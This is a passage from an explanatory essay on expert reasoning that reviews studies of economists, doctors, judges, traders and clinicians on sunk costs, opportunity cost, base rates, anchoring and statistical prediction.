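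Published work might provide a better test. In the discussion of Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Michael Otsuka suggested that order effects may have shaped the literature. In one well-known variant, the sidetrack loops back towards the five, so the trolley stops only because it hits the one person. Many philosophers still think it permissible to turn the trolley, perhaps because they first met this variant alongside the ordinary Switch case. When Otsuka showed students a case like Push and then a new looping case, most of those who gave an opinion said that killing the one was wrong in both. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and seen no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusion.

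## Economists on opportunity costs, sunk costs and authority

Philosophers disagree about what to do in trolley cases, so researchers could only test whether irrelevant details changed their verdicts. Economists have explicit rules for making choices, and those rules give a definite answer to some everyday problems.

Two of the rules concern costs. A sunk cost is one that a person has already paid and cannot recover. Nisbett gives the example of someone who bought tickets months ago for a basketball game in a nearby city. On the night of the game, the team's star isn't playing, the opponents are weaker than expected and it has begun to snow. The money is gone whether or not the ticket-holder goes, so the price of the tickets is no reason to go.

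The opportunity cost of an option is the value of the best alternative a person gives up by choosing it. For example, someone who gives up a day's pay of $150 to queue for a free phone worth $100 ends up $50 worse off.

People often let sunk costs influence them. *Why choose wisely if you have already paid?* describes a 1985 experiment by Arkes and Blumer, in which people imagined running an airline and decided whether to spend their last $1 million of research money on a plane that radar can't detect. A competitor had just begun selling a similar plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Of those who read that the company had already spent $9 million on the project, 85 per cent chose to spend the last million, compared with 17 per cent of those who read nothing about earlier spending. Some in the first group may have assumed that the project was nearly finished, but even a finished plane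 would have been worse than the competitor's.

### Economists compared with other professors

In *Who Uses the Cost-Benefit Rules of Choice?*, Larrick, Nisbett and Morgan (1993) gave problems about policy and personal life to economists, biologists and humanities professors at the University of Michigan. One problem concerned the university's decision to tear down its old hospital and build a new one, which would cost nearly as much as renovating the old one. The old hospital had been extremely expensive to build, but that expense is a sunk cost and should not affect the decision.

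The economists were much more likely than the other professors to apply the rules, both to policy questions and to personal choices such as whether to walk out of a bad film. The biologists and humanities professors were not much more likely to do so than their own students, so an academic career by itself seems to teach people little about these rules. But people who already think in terms of costs and benefits may be drawn to economics, which could explain the economists' advantage.

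Random assignment gives better evidence that people can learn the rules. In *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990) trained randomly chosen people who did not know the rules. The training affected both how people reasoned and what they reported doing. According to Nisbett, the sessions lasted less than an hour. Two weeks later the researchers telephoned students, pretending to conduct an opinion poll, much as the same group had done with statistics students, and asked questions that looked nothing like the training problems. Trained students still used the rules more than untrained ones.

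Yet undergraduates who had taken a single economics course used the rules no more than those who had taken none. The hour-long lesson probably worked better because it focused on applying two rules to ordinary decisions, while an introductory course covers hundreds of ideas and applies most of them to firms and markets.

A more recent classroom study found a small benefit from an even shorter lesson. In *Does Learning Economics Make You Less Susceptible to the Sunk Cost Fallacy?*, Milovanska-Farrington and Mateer (2025) report on 256 introductory microeconomics students at the University of Texas at Austin. The students answered eight questions about sunk costs on the first day of the course and again about halfway through the semester, straight after a 10-to-12-minute lesson. The lesson included the song "Let It Go" from the film *Frozen* as an example of not letting the past affect decisions.

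After the lesson, the average score fell from 10.5 to 8.9 on a scale from 0 to 40, where higher scores mean more influence from sunk costs. This 15 per cent drop is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Students who had taken economics before scored only slightly better than the rest at the start (10.1 against 10.8), which fits the earlier finding that one course does little. They improved more after the lesson, by 1.9 points against 1.0.

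The study had no comparison group, so the improvement could also have come from the rest of the course or from seeing the questions twice. Students had also just heard what the right answer was supposed to be. Milovanska-Farrington and Mateer left out a third survey from the end of the semester because so many students had dropped out by then, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasted. Bishop and colleagues' study of a critical-thinking class is better evidence that people can learn to ignore sunk costs, because it had both a comparison group and a later follow-up.

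None of these studies shows that people who follow the rules are better off. Economists argue that the rules must be good because they provably maximize outcomes under economists' assumptions, and because companies pay decision experts for advice. Nisbett is unconvinced, since companies also pay handwriting analysts. He relies instead on correlations from the 1993 study, in which professors who regularly used the rules had higher salaries and bigger raises, and students who used them had higher grades, even relative to what their SAT scores predicted.

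The comparison with SAT scores makes it less likely that intelligence explains the students' grades, but diligence or ambition still could. Either could lead a student both to study hard and to abandon a bad film to study. Salary is also a measure of success that suits rules telling people to count costs and benefits.

### A free ticket to see Eric Clapton

The Michigan economists did well in comparison with other professors. *Do Economists Recognize an Opportunity Cost When They See One?* (Ferraro and Taylor, 2005) reported much less flattering results for economists on a question adapted from an introductory textbook. Someone has won a free ticket to an Eric Clapton concert and can't resell it. The winner's next-best alternative is to see Bob Dylan, who is playing on the same night. A Dylan ticket costs $40, and the winner would pay up to $50 to see him on any given day. If there are no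 other costs, is the opportunity cost of seeing Clapton $0, $10, $40 or $50?

The winner who goes to see Clapton gives up a Dylan concert worth $50 but saves the $40 it would have cost, so the opportunity cost is $50 − $40 = $10. Comparing the two concerts confirms this. If seeing Clapton is worth c dollars to the winner, the free concert leaves the winner c dollars better off, while Dylan would leave the winner $10 better off. Clapton is therefore the better choice whenever c is more than 10.

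Graduate students asked 199 economists the question at the profession's main annual meeting in Philadelphia. About a third of them were still studying for a doctorate. Only 21.6 per cent chose $10, the least popular answer, while 25.1 per cent chose $0, 25.6 per cent chose $40 and 27.6 per cent chose $50.

People choosing at random would have produced much the same spread of answers, but the economists do not seem to have been guessing. They spent nearly five minutes on average on this question and five short background questions. When Ferraro and Taylor tried the question on two dozen colleagues beforehand, 21 per cent got it right, and those who got it wrong explained their answers with a mistaken idea of opportunity cost. Some confused it with the price of the Dylan ticket, and others thought a free concert couldn't have an opportunity cost.

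Neither a doctorate nor teaching experience made much difference. The table also includes 358 undergraduates who answered the question in the first week of a microeconomics course.

| Group | Chose $10 |
|---|---|
| Economists who had taught an introductory course | 22.5% |
| Economists who had not | 19.5% |
| Economists with doctorates | 23.4% |
| Doctoral students in economics | about 20% |
| Undergraduates who had never taken economics | 17.2% |
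| Undergraduates who had taken economics before | 7.4% |

Graduates of the top 30 departments did no better than graduates of other departments. Specialists in microeconomic theory, the branch closest to the question, did best, but there were only seven of them, and three answered correctly. The gap between all the economists and the undergraduates with no economics could easily be due to chance.

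The 7.4 per cent is well below the 25 per cent that random guessing would have produced, so students who had taken economics must have learned something that steered them towards the wrong options. Ferraro and Taylor found a plausible source in nine popular textbooks. Six defined opportunity cost in phrases like "the value of the next-best alternative", and most used examples in which the alternative brings benefits but has no costs, such as the wages that a college student forgoes. Ferraro and Taylor judged that seven of the nine did not give readers enough information to answer the question. Graduate school may never correct the misunderstanding. One colleague, who taught microeconomic theory to doctoral students, reached the correct answer of $10 only after choosing all three wrong ones. He said, "I don't remember hearing that word used in graduate school."

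### Was there a right answer?

Potter and Sanders (2012), in a reply also called *Do Economists Recognize an Opportunity Cost When They See One?*, argue that all four options are defensible, so the question did not measure whether economists understand the concept. Their reasons are that economists can account for opportunity cost in more than one way, and that what someone will pay for one thing can depend on whether they have a substitute for it.

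Together, these ideas can produce every answer. If opportunity cost means the whole value of the alternative, without subtracting its price, the answer is $50. But someone with a free Clapton ticket might have less need of another concert that night and be willing to pay only $40 for Dylan. The whole value of the alternative would then be $40, and its value minus the ticket price would be $0.

The defence of $50 is good. It follows the definition in many textbooks, and someone who uses the term this way can still choose the right concert by counting the $40 saved. If $50 is acceptable, 49 per cent of the economists gave an acceptable answer. The defence of $40 and $0 is much weaker, because it depends on a drop in the value of the Dylan concert that is not in the question. Few respondents are likely to have had substitute goods in mind, given how Ferraro and Taylor's colleagues explained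 their answers.

In a second survey, Ferraro and Taylor kept the story but avoided the disputed term "opportunity cost". They asked how much seeing Clapton would have to be worth, at minimum, for the winner to choose his concert. The answer is $10 under any definition of opportunity cost, unless Clapton's concert makes Dylan's less valuable. Of 34 people, some at the Philadelphia meeting and others in economics departments in Georgia, 15 (44 per cent) answered correctly, about twice the share in the original survey.

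The improvement suggests that much of the poor performance was due to the term. But more than half still got a simple choice between two concerts wrong after the rewording, and the term can't explain those mistakes. With so few respondents, the true share of economists who would answer correctly could be anywhere from about 30 to 60 per cent. It would also help to know how biologists do on the reworded question. These results are compatible with the Michigan study, which showed only that economists apply the rules more often than other professors. Economists could be better at noticing that a rule applies and still make mistakes when they have to calculate.

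### Famous names and economic arguments

In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) tested whether the name attached to an argument affects economists' opinion of it. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to rate their agreement with 15 statements on subjects such as globalization, intellectual property and women in economics. Everyone read the same statements, but they were randomly shown a mainstream source, a less mainstream one or no source.

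Changing a statement's source from mainstream to less mainstream reduced economists' agreement with it by 7.3 per cent, or 0.22 standard deviations. Removing the source reduced agreement by 11.3 per cent, or 0.35 standard deviations. Yet 82 per cent of the economists said that people should judge a statement only by its content.

The same researchers ran a similar experiment on 2,735 economics students in ten countries between October 2017 and April 2018. Javdani and Chang (2025), in *Manufacturing 'Economics' Minds*, report that average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.55 for statements attributed to a mainstream source, about 3.37 for those attributed to a less mainstream source, and 3.15 for those with no source. Of the students, 67 per cent said they judged arguments on substance alone.

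The effects were larger among doctoral students. Attributing a statement to a less mainstream source reduced their agreement by 0.23 standard deviations, compared with about 0.09 for undergraduates and master's students. Removing the source reduced it by 0.41, compared with 0.27. Doctoral students were also the most likely to say that a statement should be judged only on its substance (76.5 per cent, against 55.3 per cent of undergraduates). Javdani and Chang suggest that long exposure to mainstream economics strengthens the bias, or that students who dislike mainstream economics leave before reaching a doctorate. The study tested each student once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

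A simpler possibility is that the names mean more to doctoral students because they know more about the people named. An undergraduate who has never heard of the economist Anwar Shaikh has less reason to react to his name, although the researchers supplied each source's affiliation and the title of a publication.

Whether any of this is a bias depends on when it is reasonable to defer to a source. Suppose a reader thinks a claim about trade is as likely to be true as false, and a certain economist would endorse 80 per cent of true claims of this kind and 40 per cent of false ones. A reader who learns that this economist endorses the claim should raise its probability to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67 per cent. If the economist would endorse true and false claims equally often, the reader should leave the probability at 50 per cent.

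Deferring to a source therefore makes sense when it has a good record on that kind of question and the reader can't check the evidence. It makes less sense when readers can assess the whole argument themselves, or when the statement is mainly a value judgement, because nobody has a record of being right about values. Many of the statements in these experiments mixed facts with values. Doctoral students should also have had less need than undergraduates to rely on a famous name.

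The source can matter even when a statement criticizes economics. In one statement, the economist Dani Rodrik argues that the profession pushes its members to think alike. Three-quarters of the students agreed with it, but agreement fell by 0.16 standard deviations when they thought Shaikh, a prominent critic of the mainstream, had written it. Javdani and Chang find this ironic, because the students were showing the conformity they condemned. But a criticism of the mainstream is stronger evidence when it comes from someone inside it, who has less to gain from making it. The largest fall in agreement in the student experiment was also for a statement that criticized mainstream economics.

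The effect of removing the source is also hard to interpret because the researchers told students who saw no names that the sources had been withheld so that people would judge the statements on content alone. That instruction may have made these students more critical and so caused part of the fall.

The experiments are more convincing as evidence that economists misjudge what influences them. Fewer than one in five admitted to considering the author. For them to account for the whole effect, their agreement would have had to fall by more than a standard deviation on average when the source changed, and by nearly two when it was removed. It is much more likely that many who claimed to judge only the content also reacted to the names. The experiments can't show whether economists misjudge their influences more than other academics do, because no other academics took part.

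### Selfish choices and low expectations

Researchers have often found that economics students make more selfish choices than other students in experiments with money. On its own, this isn't evidence that they reason better or worse, because people who reason equally well can choose differently if they want different things or expect others to behave differently.

Gerlach (2017), in *The games economists play*, tried to find out why economics students behave more selfishly than other students. He recruited 165 students at a British university for a game with three roles. A proposer has £12 and can offer any part of it to a receiver. A judge, who has £7, can accept the division or pay £2 to replace it with another. Each student played all three roles, and Gerlach later paid a randomly chosen few according to the results. He also asked the students how much they expected to receive from a proposer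 and how much would be fair.

| | Economics | Arts | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | £2.83 | £4.75 | £4.79 |
| Offer expected from others | £2.88 | £4.21 | £3.98 |
| Offer considered fair | £5.06 | £5.27 | £5.32 |
| Judges who overruled an offer they thought unfair | 16% | 48% | 60% |

The economics students had much the same idea of fairness as everyone else. They were also about as likely to mention fairness when explaining their offers, once Gerlach adjusted for the larger number of women among the arts students. But they expected less from other people, which statistically accounted for about half of the gap in offers. Gerlach concludes that they behaved more selfishly partly because they thought others would.

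Expectations, unlike preferences, can be wrong. The average offer from all the students in the study was about £4.28. The economics students underestimated it by £1.40, while the other students were nearly right. The economics students' guess almost exactly matched their own offers. They may have assumed that everyone thinks as they do, or that the other players were economists too.

Low expectations are a less convincing explanation of what the economics students did as judges. By then they had seen the offer and considered it unfair, so their reluctance to spend £2 on correcting it may show that they cared more about the money. There were only 42 economics students, and some may have chosen a selfish offer first and then assumed others would do the same.

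The study also can't show whether economics courses lower people's expectations or whether pessimists choose economics. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits found that people exposed to economics instructors were more selfish in an experiment, which is some evidence that teaching plays a part.

### How many workers to dismiss

In *A Sceptic's Comment on the Study of Economics* (2006), the economist Ariel Rubinstein reported a survey that found a difference in preferences rather than expectations. Israeli students imagined being vice president of a pest-control company with 196 workers whom it could dismiss. The company was still profitable, but a recession had reduced its profits. A table showed that it would make 0.4 million shekels a year if it kept all 196 workers, 1 million if it kept 170, 1.6 million if it kept 144 and 2 million if it kept 100. Profits would be lower if it kept fewer than 100.

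Some students saw a formula instead of the table, though the law and philosophy students saw only the table. The formula gave the profit from employing x workers as 2√x − 0.1x − 8, in millions of shekels. Profit is highest at 100 workers, where 1/√x = 0.1 and an extra worker adds nothing to it. Rubinstein then asked everyone what a real vice president would do. The percentages leave out the few students who kept fewer than 100 workers, most of whom probably made a mistake.

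| Students | Maximized profit (table) | Maximized profit (formula) | Thought a real manager would (table) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, Hebrew University | 49% | 74% | 57% |
| Economics, Tel Aviv | 45% | 77% | 54% |
| Business (MBA) | 33% | 73% | 47% |
| Law | 27% | – | 58% |
| Mathematics | 16% | 75% | 48% |
| Philosophy | 13% | – | 45% |

With the table, economics students were about three times as likely as mathematics or philosophy students to maximize profit, and more than a third of the philosophy students dismissed nobody. The economics students were more willing to do what most students expected a real manager to do. They did not simply have a lower opinion of how companies behave, since the groups made similar predictions about the manager.

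The way the problem was presented affected students' answers more than the subject they studied. With the formula, about three-quarters of every group maximized profit. The share rose from 16 to 75 per cent among mathematics students and from 41 to 71 per cent among doctoral students in economics, most of them at Harvard. Rubinstein suspects that mathematical exercises teach economics students to look for a maximum and forget the people whom the numbers represent. The formula does seem to have had that effect on students in other subjects. It also hid information, because students had to calculate for themselves how little profit the company would lose by keeping 144 workers.

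The results are weaker evidence that economics courses change people's values. Rubinstein had planned to question economics students before they began their degrees, but could not for technical reasons. He accepts that he can't rule out selection. He also surveyed readers of an Israeli business newspaper, where 36 per cent of economics graduates maximized profit, compared with 25 per cent of readers who had never studied economics. That difference could come from a lasting effect of the degree or a lasting difference in personality.

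Students may also have understood the task differently. *Large Effects of Small Cues* argues that people's answers depend on whether the situation makes them think of a market, where firms maximize profit, or of a social relationship with long-serving workers. Economics students may be quicker to see a market. Someone who thinks managers have a duty to maximize profit would say that the students who chose to do so answered correctly, and might worry that half of the economics students chose otherwise.

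## Doctors, judges and traders tested on their own work

Experts who fail problems about runaway boxcars or choosing between Eric Clapton and Bob Dylan may still reason well at work, where they don't face such problems. Researchers have therefore tested doctors, judges and traders on problems from their own professions. The most useful studies also give these problems to novices, because professionals may make the same mistakes but less often.

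### A positive test for a rare disease

In 1978 Casscells and colleagues gave a group of doctors a problem about a screening test for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The test has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, meaning that 5 per cent of healthy people test positive. The doctors had to estimate the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, knowing nothing about the person's symptoms. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, report that 18 per cent of the doctors gave the correct answer, about 2 per cent, while 45 per cent answered 95 per cent.

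Suppose the test never misses anyone who is ill. Then 0.1 per cent of all people are ill and test positive. The other 99.9 per cent are healthy, and 5 per cent of them test positive, which is 4.995 per cent of all people. The chance of being ill given a positive result is 0.1 / (0.1 + 4.995) = 0.0196, or about 2 per cent.

The same calculation is easier with counts of people. Of 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive. About 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive. So one of the roughly 51 people who test positive is ill, or about 2 per cent.

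The original question did not say how often the test misses people who are ill, but this doesn't excuse an answer of 95 per cent, because any misses would make the correct answer lower. Doctors who gave that answer probably confused the share of healthy people who test negative, which is 95 per cent, with the share of people testing positive who are ill. They also neglected the base rate, which is how common a condition is in the relevant population.

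The base rate can greatly change what a test result means. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) gives the example of a rapid Covid test that detects 80 per cent of infections and gives 2 per cent of uninfected people a false positive. If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, someone with a positive result has a 2 per cent chance of being infected. If 1 in 10 are infected, the chance is 82 per cent.

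Manrai and colleagues asked the 1978 question again at a single hospital and published the results in 2014. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that 14 of 61 people answered correctly, including 6 of the 25 senior doctors and 2 of the 10 medical students. The most common answer was again 95 per cent, which 27 people gave, according to the paper, as quoted in *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math* (Greenspun, 2015). The study had too few students to rule out a moderate benefit of experience, but most of the senior doctors clearly lacked the skill.

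In a study published in November 2026, Hefter and colleagues used a larger comparison group. They gave eight problems about medical tests to 30 doctors and 56 students of psychology and medicine. On average, the doctors answered 23 per cent of the problems correctly and the students 17 per cent. The two groups did not differ significantly on the study's main measure, which also took account of how confident people were in each answer. The comparison may have been a demanding one, because psychology students study statistics.

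Specialists and senior physicians answered about 29 per cent of the problems correctly, while residents, who are still training in a specialty, answered 13 per cent correctly. Half of the problems were multiple choice with four options, so the residents scored about what they would have by guessing on those and getting the rest wrong. Experience may have taught the senior doctors to take account of base rates, or doctors who reason well may be more likely to reach senior positions. Both groups had the same average score on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is some evidence against the second explanation. But there were only 11 residents, and Hefter and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

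Doctors seem to go wrong with realistic cases as well as with the 1978 question. In practice, their patients usually have symptoms, so the base rate is higher than in the question. If a quarter of the people tested in the question were ill, a positive result would mean an 87 per cent chance of illness, and an answer of 95 per cent would be a small mistake. But *Doctors overestimate disease likelihood in common clinical scenarios*, published by the limbic, describes a survey in which 553 American doctors, nurses and physician assistants overestimated the probability of disease in four everyday clinical situations. So although medical students at Michigan got better at statistical reasoning, medical training does not reliably teach people to interpret a test result.

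### Counts instead of percentages

Counts make these problems easier because they already include the base rate. People given percentages have to multiply each error rate by the size of the group it applies to, while people given counts only have to add the 1 true positive to the 50 false positives and work out what share of the total is ill.

When Cosmides and Tooby rewrote the 1978 question with counts, 72 per cent of people solved it. But they tested different people, and in their version they also explained what a false positive was and stated that the test detected everyone who was ill. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested a variety of problems and found success rates of nearly 50 per cent with counts and 16 per cent with percentages.

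Later results have been less impressive. Presenting Bayesian problems with counts instead of percentages helps a great deal, but most people still get the answer wrong. A 2017 review by McDowell and Jacobs, cited in Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, pooled earlier studies and found that 24 per cent of people solved such problems with counts and 4 per cent with percentages. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 36 per cent of 329 medical and psychology students solved a problem with counts.

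Counts may also help patients less than they help clinicians. Pighin et al. (2016) repeated an earlier study with members of the public and concluded that the reported benefit of counts came from how that study's researchers had scored the answers. They also found that counts could lead people to evaluations that contradicted the correct one.

A short lesson can teach people to convert percentages into counts for themselves. In *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (2023), Feufel, Keller and colleagues gave 577 medical students an hour's training with medical examples, then tested them on problems about other subjects. One problem asked for the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red, in a forest where 20 per cent of the mushrooms are red. A red mushroom has a 20 per cent chance of being poisonous, and any other mushroom has a 5 per cent chance. Of 100 mushrooms, 4 are red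 and poisonous (20 per cent of 20) and 4 are poisonous but not red (5 per cent of 80), so the answer is 50 per cent.

About 35 per cent of the students solved this problem before the lesson and 64 per cent afterwards. On a problem about the members of a choir, which already used counts, the share rose from 68 to 89 per cent. The students had therefore learned something they could use outside medicine. But the study probably overstates the lasting benefit, because the students answered the same two questions both times, were retested straight after the lesson, and were not compared with an untrained group.

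### Asking prices and house values

Anchoring is the tendency for people's numerical estimates to move towards a number they have just considered. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, people spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who had seen 65 gave higher estimates.

In 1987 Northcraft and Neale tested whether expertise prevents an asking price from influencing valuations. EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties* reports that they asked 54 students and 47 estate agents with an average of nine years' experience to estimate the value of a house. Everyone received an information pack that included the asking price, which differed between participants. Both students and agents gave higher valuations when the asking price was higher.

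A later experiment suggests that real estate agents are less susceptible to anchoring than students, but still very susceptible. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* (Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues, 2019) reports an anchoring index of 67 per cent for agents and 86 per cent for students. The index is the difference between the average estimates of people shown a high price and people shown a low one, divided by the difference between the two prices. If the two asking prices were $10,000 apart, the agents' average estimates would differ by $6,700 and the students' by $8,600.

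Some of this influence may be reasonable. A seller may know about a leaking roof or a planned railway station, so an asking price is some evidence of what a house is worth. A random number would be a better test because it contains no information about the house.

### Judges and random numbers

*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), a review of research on anchoring in court, describes the experiments with random numbers in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006). In one, German judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had shoplifted for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. They were told that the number was random, but those who saw nine months still gave longer sentences.

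In another experiment, junior lawyers playing the part of a judge threw dice to determine the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to give three or nine. Here too, the lawyers gave longer sentences after throwing a nine, although 79 per cent of them said the number was irrelevant to their decision.

Anchoring biased experienced judges and junior lawyers equally in this group's experiments, but the judges were much more certain of their decisions. Because everyone tested had legal training, the experiments can't show whether that training reduces anchoring, but they suggest that more years in court don't reduce it. Judges may get too little feedback to learn from. Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition depends on quick feedback, and Collins notes in *Expertise* that judges don't quickly find out the results of their parole decisions.

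Other researchers have found anchoring in judges. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie tested more than 600 trial judges in three countries and found that misleading numbers affected the damages and sentences the judges set. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues combined 29 studies of lay people and professionals. The average difference was 0.58 standard deviations between people who saw an anchor and people who did not, and 0.91 between people who saw different anchors. The true effects may be smaller, because some studies with weak results appear to have gone unpublished.

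The evidence for random anchors is weaker. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which combined 2,601 results from many fields, found a large average effect even after correction for unpublished studies, but it also found evidence that random numbers have a smaller effect, or none. We can therefore be more confident that judges give too much weight to numbers from lawyers and witnesses than that a dice roll can change the sentence they give.

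Teichman, Zamir and Ritov (2023), in *Biases in legal decision-making*, compared how lay people, law students and legal professionals, including prosecutors and defence lawyers, answered problems. The German experiments lacked this comparison. An irrelevant number influenced the lay people and the students but not the professionals. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, so the study needs repeating, but it is the most direct evidence that legal practice protects against anchoring.

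The same professionals were as prone as everyone else to outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it happened to turn out. Practice in a job may therefore protect people from one bias but not another. Lawyers regularly have to discount numbers they hear, such as an opponent's inflated damages claim, but they usually examine a decision only after it has turned out badly.

Engel (2022), in *Judicial Decision-Making*, surveyed the experiments on judges and found that judges show most of the familiar biases. They neglect base rates, show framing effects and overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. In real cases, asylum judges have shown the gambler's fallacy, the expectation that chance will even out.

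Engel also reports that professional judges' political opinions did not affect their decisions in one study, whereas lay people's did, and that panels of judges made fewer mistakes than judges working alone. Simply counting the panel members' votes was enough to produce this benefit. Courts may therefore be less biased than experiments on individual judges suggest, at least when several judges decide a case together.

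### Traders who own things and traders who fear losses

Two studies by the economist John List and a colleague suggest that whether financial markets correct mistakes better than courts depends on the mistake. Markets might have an advantage because traders lose money when they are wrong.

The first concerned the endowment effect, in which people value something more because they own it. Suppose a researcher gives each person either a mug or a bar of chocolate at random, then lets them exchange it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half would swap, because about half would have received the item they liked less. In practice, people tend to keep whatever they were given. *Financial Forecasting in the Lab and the Field* (Bao, Corgnet and colleagues, 2022) cites List's 2003 study as one of several in which people with more market experience showed less of this effect. Experience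 may have taught them to part with things, or people who part with things easily may be more likely to become traders.

The second study was about myopic loss aversion. People are loss-averse if losses matter more to them than equal gains, and myopic if they judge each result separately instead of considering the long run. Suppose someone cares two and a half times as much about losing a dollar as about gaining one, and is offered a bet on a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100. Judged alone, the bet is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 100 = −25, so the person refuses it. Two such bets together have a 25 per cent chance of winning $400, a 50 per cent chance of winning $100 and a 25 per cent chance of losing $200. Judged as a pair, they are worth 0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 2.5 × 200 = +25, so the same person accepts them. Someone who checks investments too often may likewise reject ones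 that would be attractive over a longer period.

In 2005 Haigh and List reported that traders at the Chicago Board of Trade showed more myopic loss aversion than students. The two findings are compatible, because buying and selling for a living gives traders constant practice in giving things up, but watching prices all day may also get them into the habit of reacting to every small loss.

Other comparisons of financial professionals with students are just as mixed, and students often did at least as well. Bao and colleagues cite one study in which professionals were more overconfident than students, and another in which they were less influenced by how a graph presented past share prices. In a third, professionals were better at judging how reliable information was, but did not earn significantly more.

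### Financial analysts and students in Osaka

These experiments may have been too artificial to reveal what professionals know. Bao and colleagues therefore gave Japanese financial analysts and students at Osaka University four forecasting tasks, one of which resembled the analysts' real work. The analysts had more than ten years' experience on average. Each task involved 153 to 212 analysts and 155 to 228 students.

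| What participants had to forecast | Who did better |
|---|---|
| The next step in a chart generated by a process like coin tossing | No clear difference |
| The next price or return of an unnamed share, from 12 monthly figures | Analysts |
| The price of an unnamed share 30 days ahead, from a year of daily prices | Students |
| The Nikkei index of Japanese shares three to four weeks ahead | Analysts |

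The analysts' advantage on the monthly figures came from versions of the task in which people had to convert prices into returns or returns into prices. Their Nikkei forecasts were off by 5.1 per cent on average, and the students' by 7.1 per cent. After correction for the number of comparisons, all three differences in the table narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08). Bao and colleagues reply that they had predicted the Nikkei difference.

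The two groups scored similarly on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the researchers used to measure cognitive ability, so ability on this measure can't explain the analysts' advantage. The analysts did much better on a financial quiz, and adjusting for quiz scores reduced their lead on the Nikkei by 62 per cent. Adjusting for effort or for the use of paid information services reduced it much less, and analysts with more years of experience did no better than the others.

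This suggests that the analysts' knowledge helped them, but the quiz results can't establish that. The analysts answered 91 per cent of the questions correctly, so a high score is partly a sign of being an analyst. Adjusting for quiz scores could therefore reduce the analysts' lead even if its cause were something else, such as a habit of following the index. The study also doesn't show that cognitive ability is unimportant in forecasting, because the researchers chose students from a highly selective university to match the analysts' ability. Students from a less selective university did worse on two of the three tasks they tried, and their lower reflection scores accounted for part of the gap.

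Both analysts and students would have done better on the Nikkei by assuming that the index would not change, a forecast that would have been wrong by only 2.1 per cent on average. The prizes may have encouraged people to predict a change, because only the most accurate forecaster in each group won anything and many others would probably have made the obvious forecast too.

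## Clinical psychologists compared with statistical formulas

The Japanese analysts would have forecast the Nikkei more accurately with a simple rule than they did with their own judgement. Researchers have compared professionals with simple rules since at least 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. For each offender, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, pointed to success on parole. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Grove and Meehl knew of no earlier comparison when they wrote *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

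In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed Burgess's study and others like it in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. According to figures quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, two of the psychiatrists were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time when they predicted success, compared with 76 per cent for Burgess's count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the count. They also left some doubtful cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

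Meehl found 16 to 20 such studies, depending on how strictly he selected them. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the clinicians', or more so. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because of a statistical error. Nearly all the studies predicted success in education or training, a return to crime, or recovery from psychosis.

In a clinical prediction, as Meehl used the term, someone thinks about the facts of a case and forms an opinion. In a mechanical one, a fixed procedure such as an equation or a table turns the facts into a prediction, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. The facts can be of any kind, including a clinician's opinion. In 1941 Wittman published a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, and one item was a psychiatrist's opinion on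 whether the patient had what Freudians call an anal or an oral character. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90 per cent of the patients who recovered and 85 per cent of those who did not improve, compared with 52 and 49 per cent for the psychiatric staff.

Clinicians often predicted less accurately than formulas even when they had more information. Sarbin compared counsellors at the University of Minnesota with a clerk who put two numbers, a student's school rank and aptitude score, into an equation. The counsellors had both numbers, further test results, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. For 73 men, the counsellors' predictions correlated 0.35 with first-term grades, while the clerk's correlated 0.45. For 89 women, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.70.

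Meehl was cautious about these early results. He pointed out that little was known about the skill of many of the clinicians, and that some researchers had tested a formula on the same people they used to build it, which makes a formula look better than it is.

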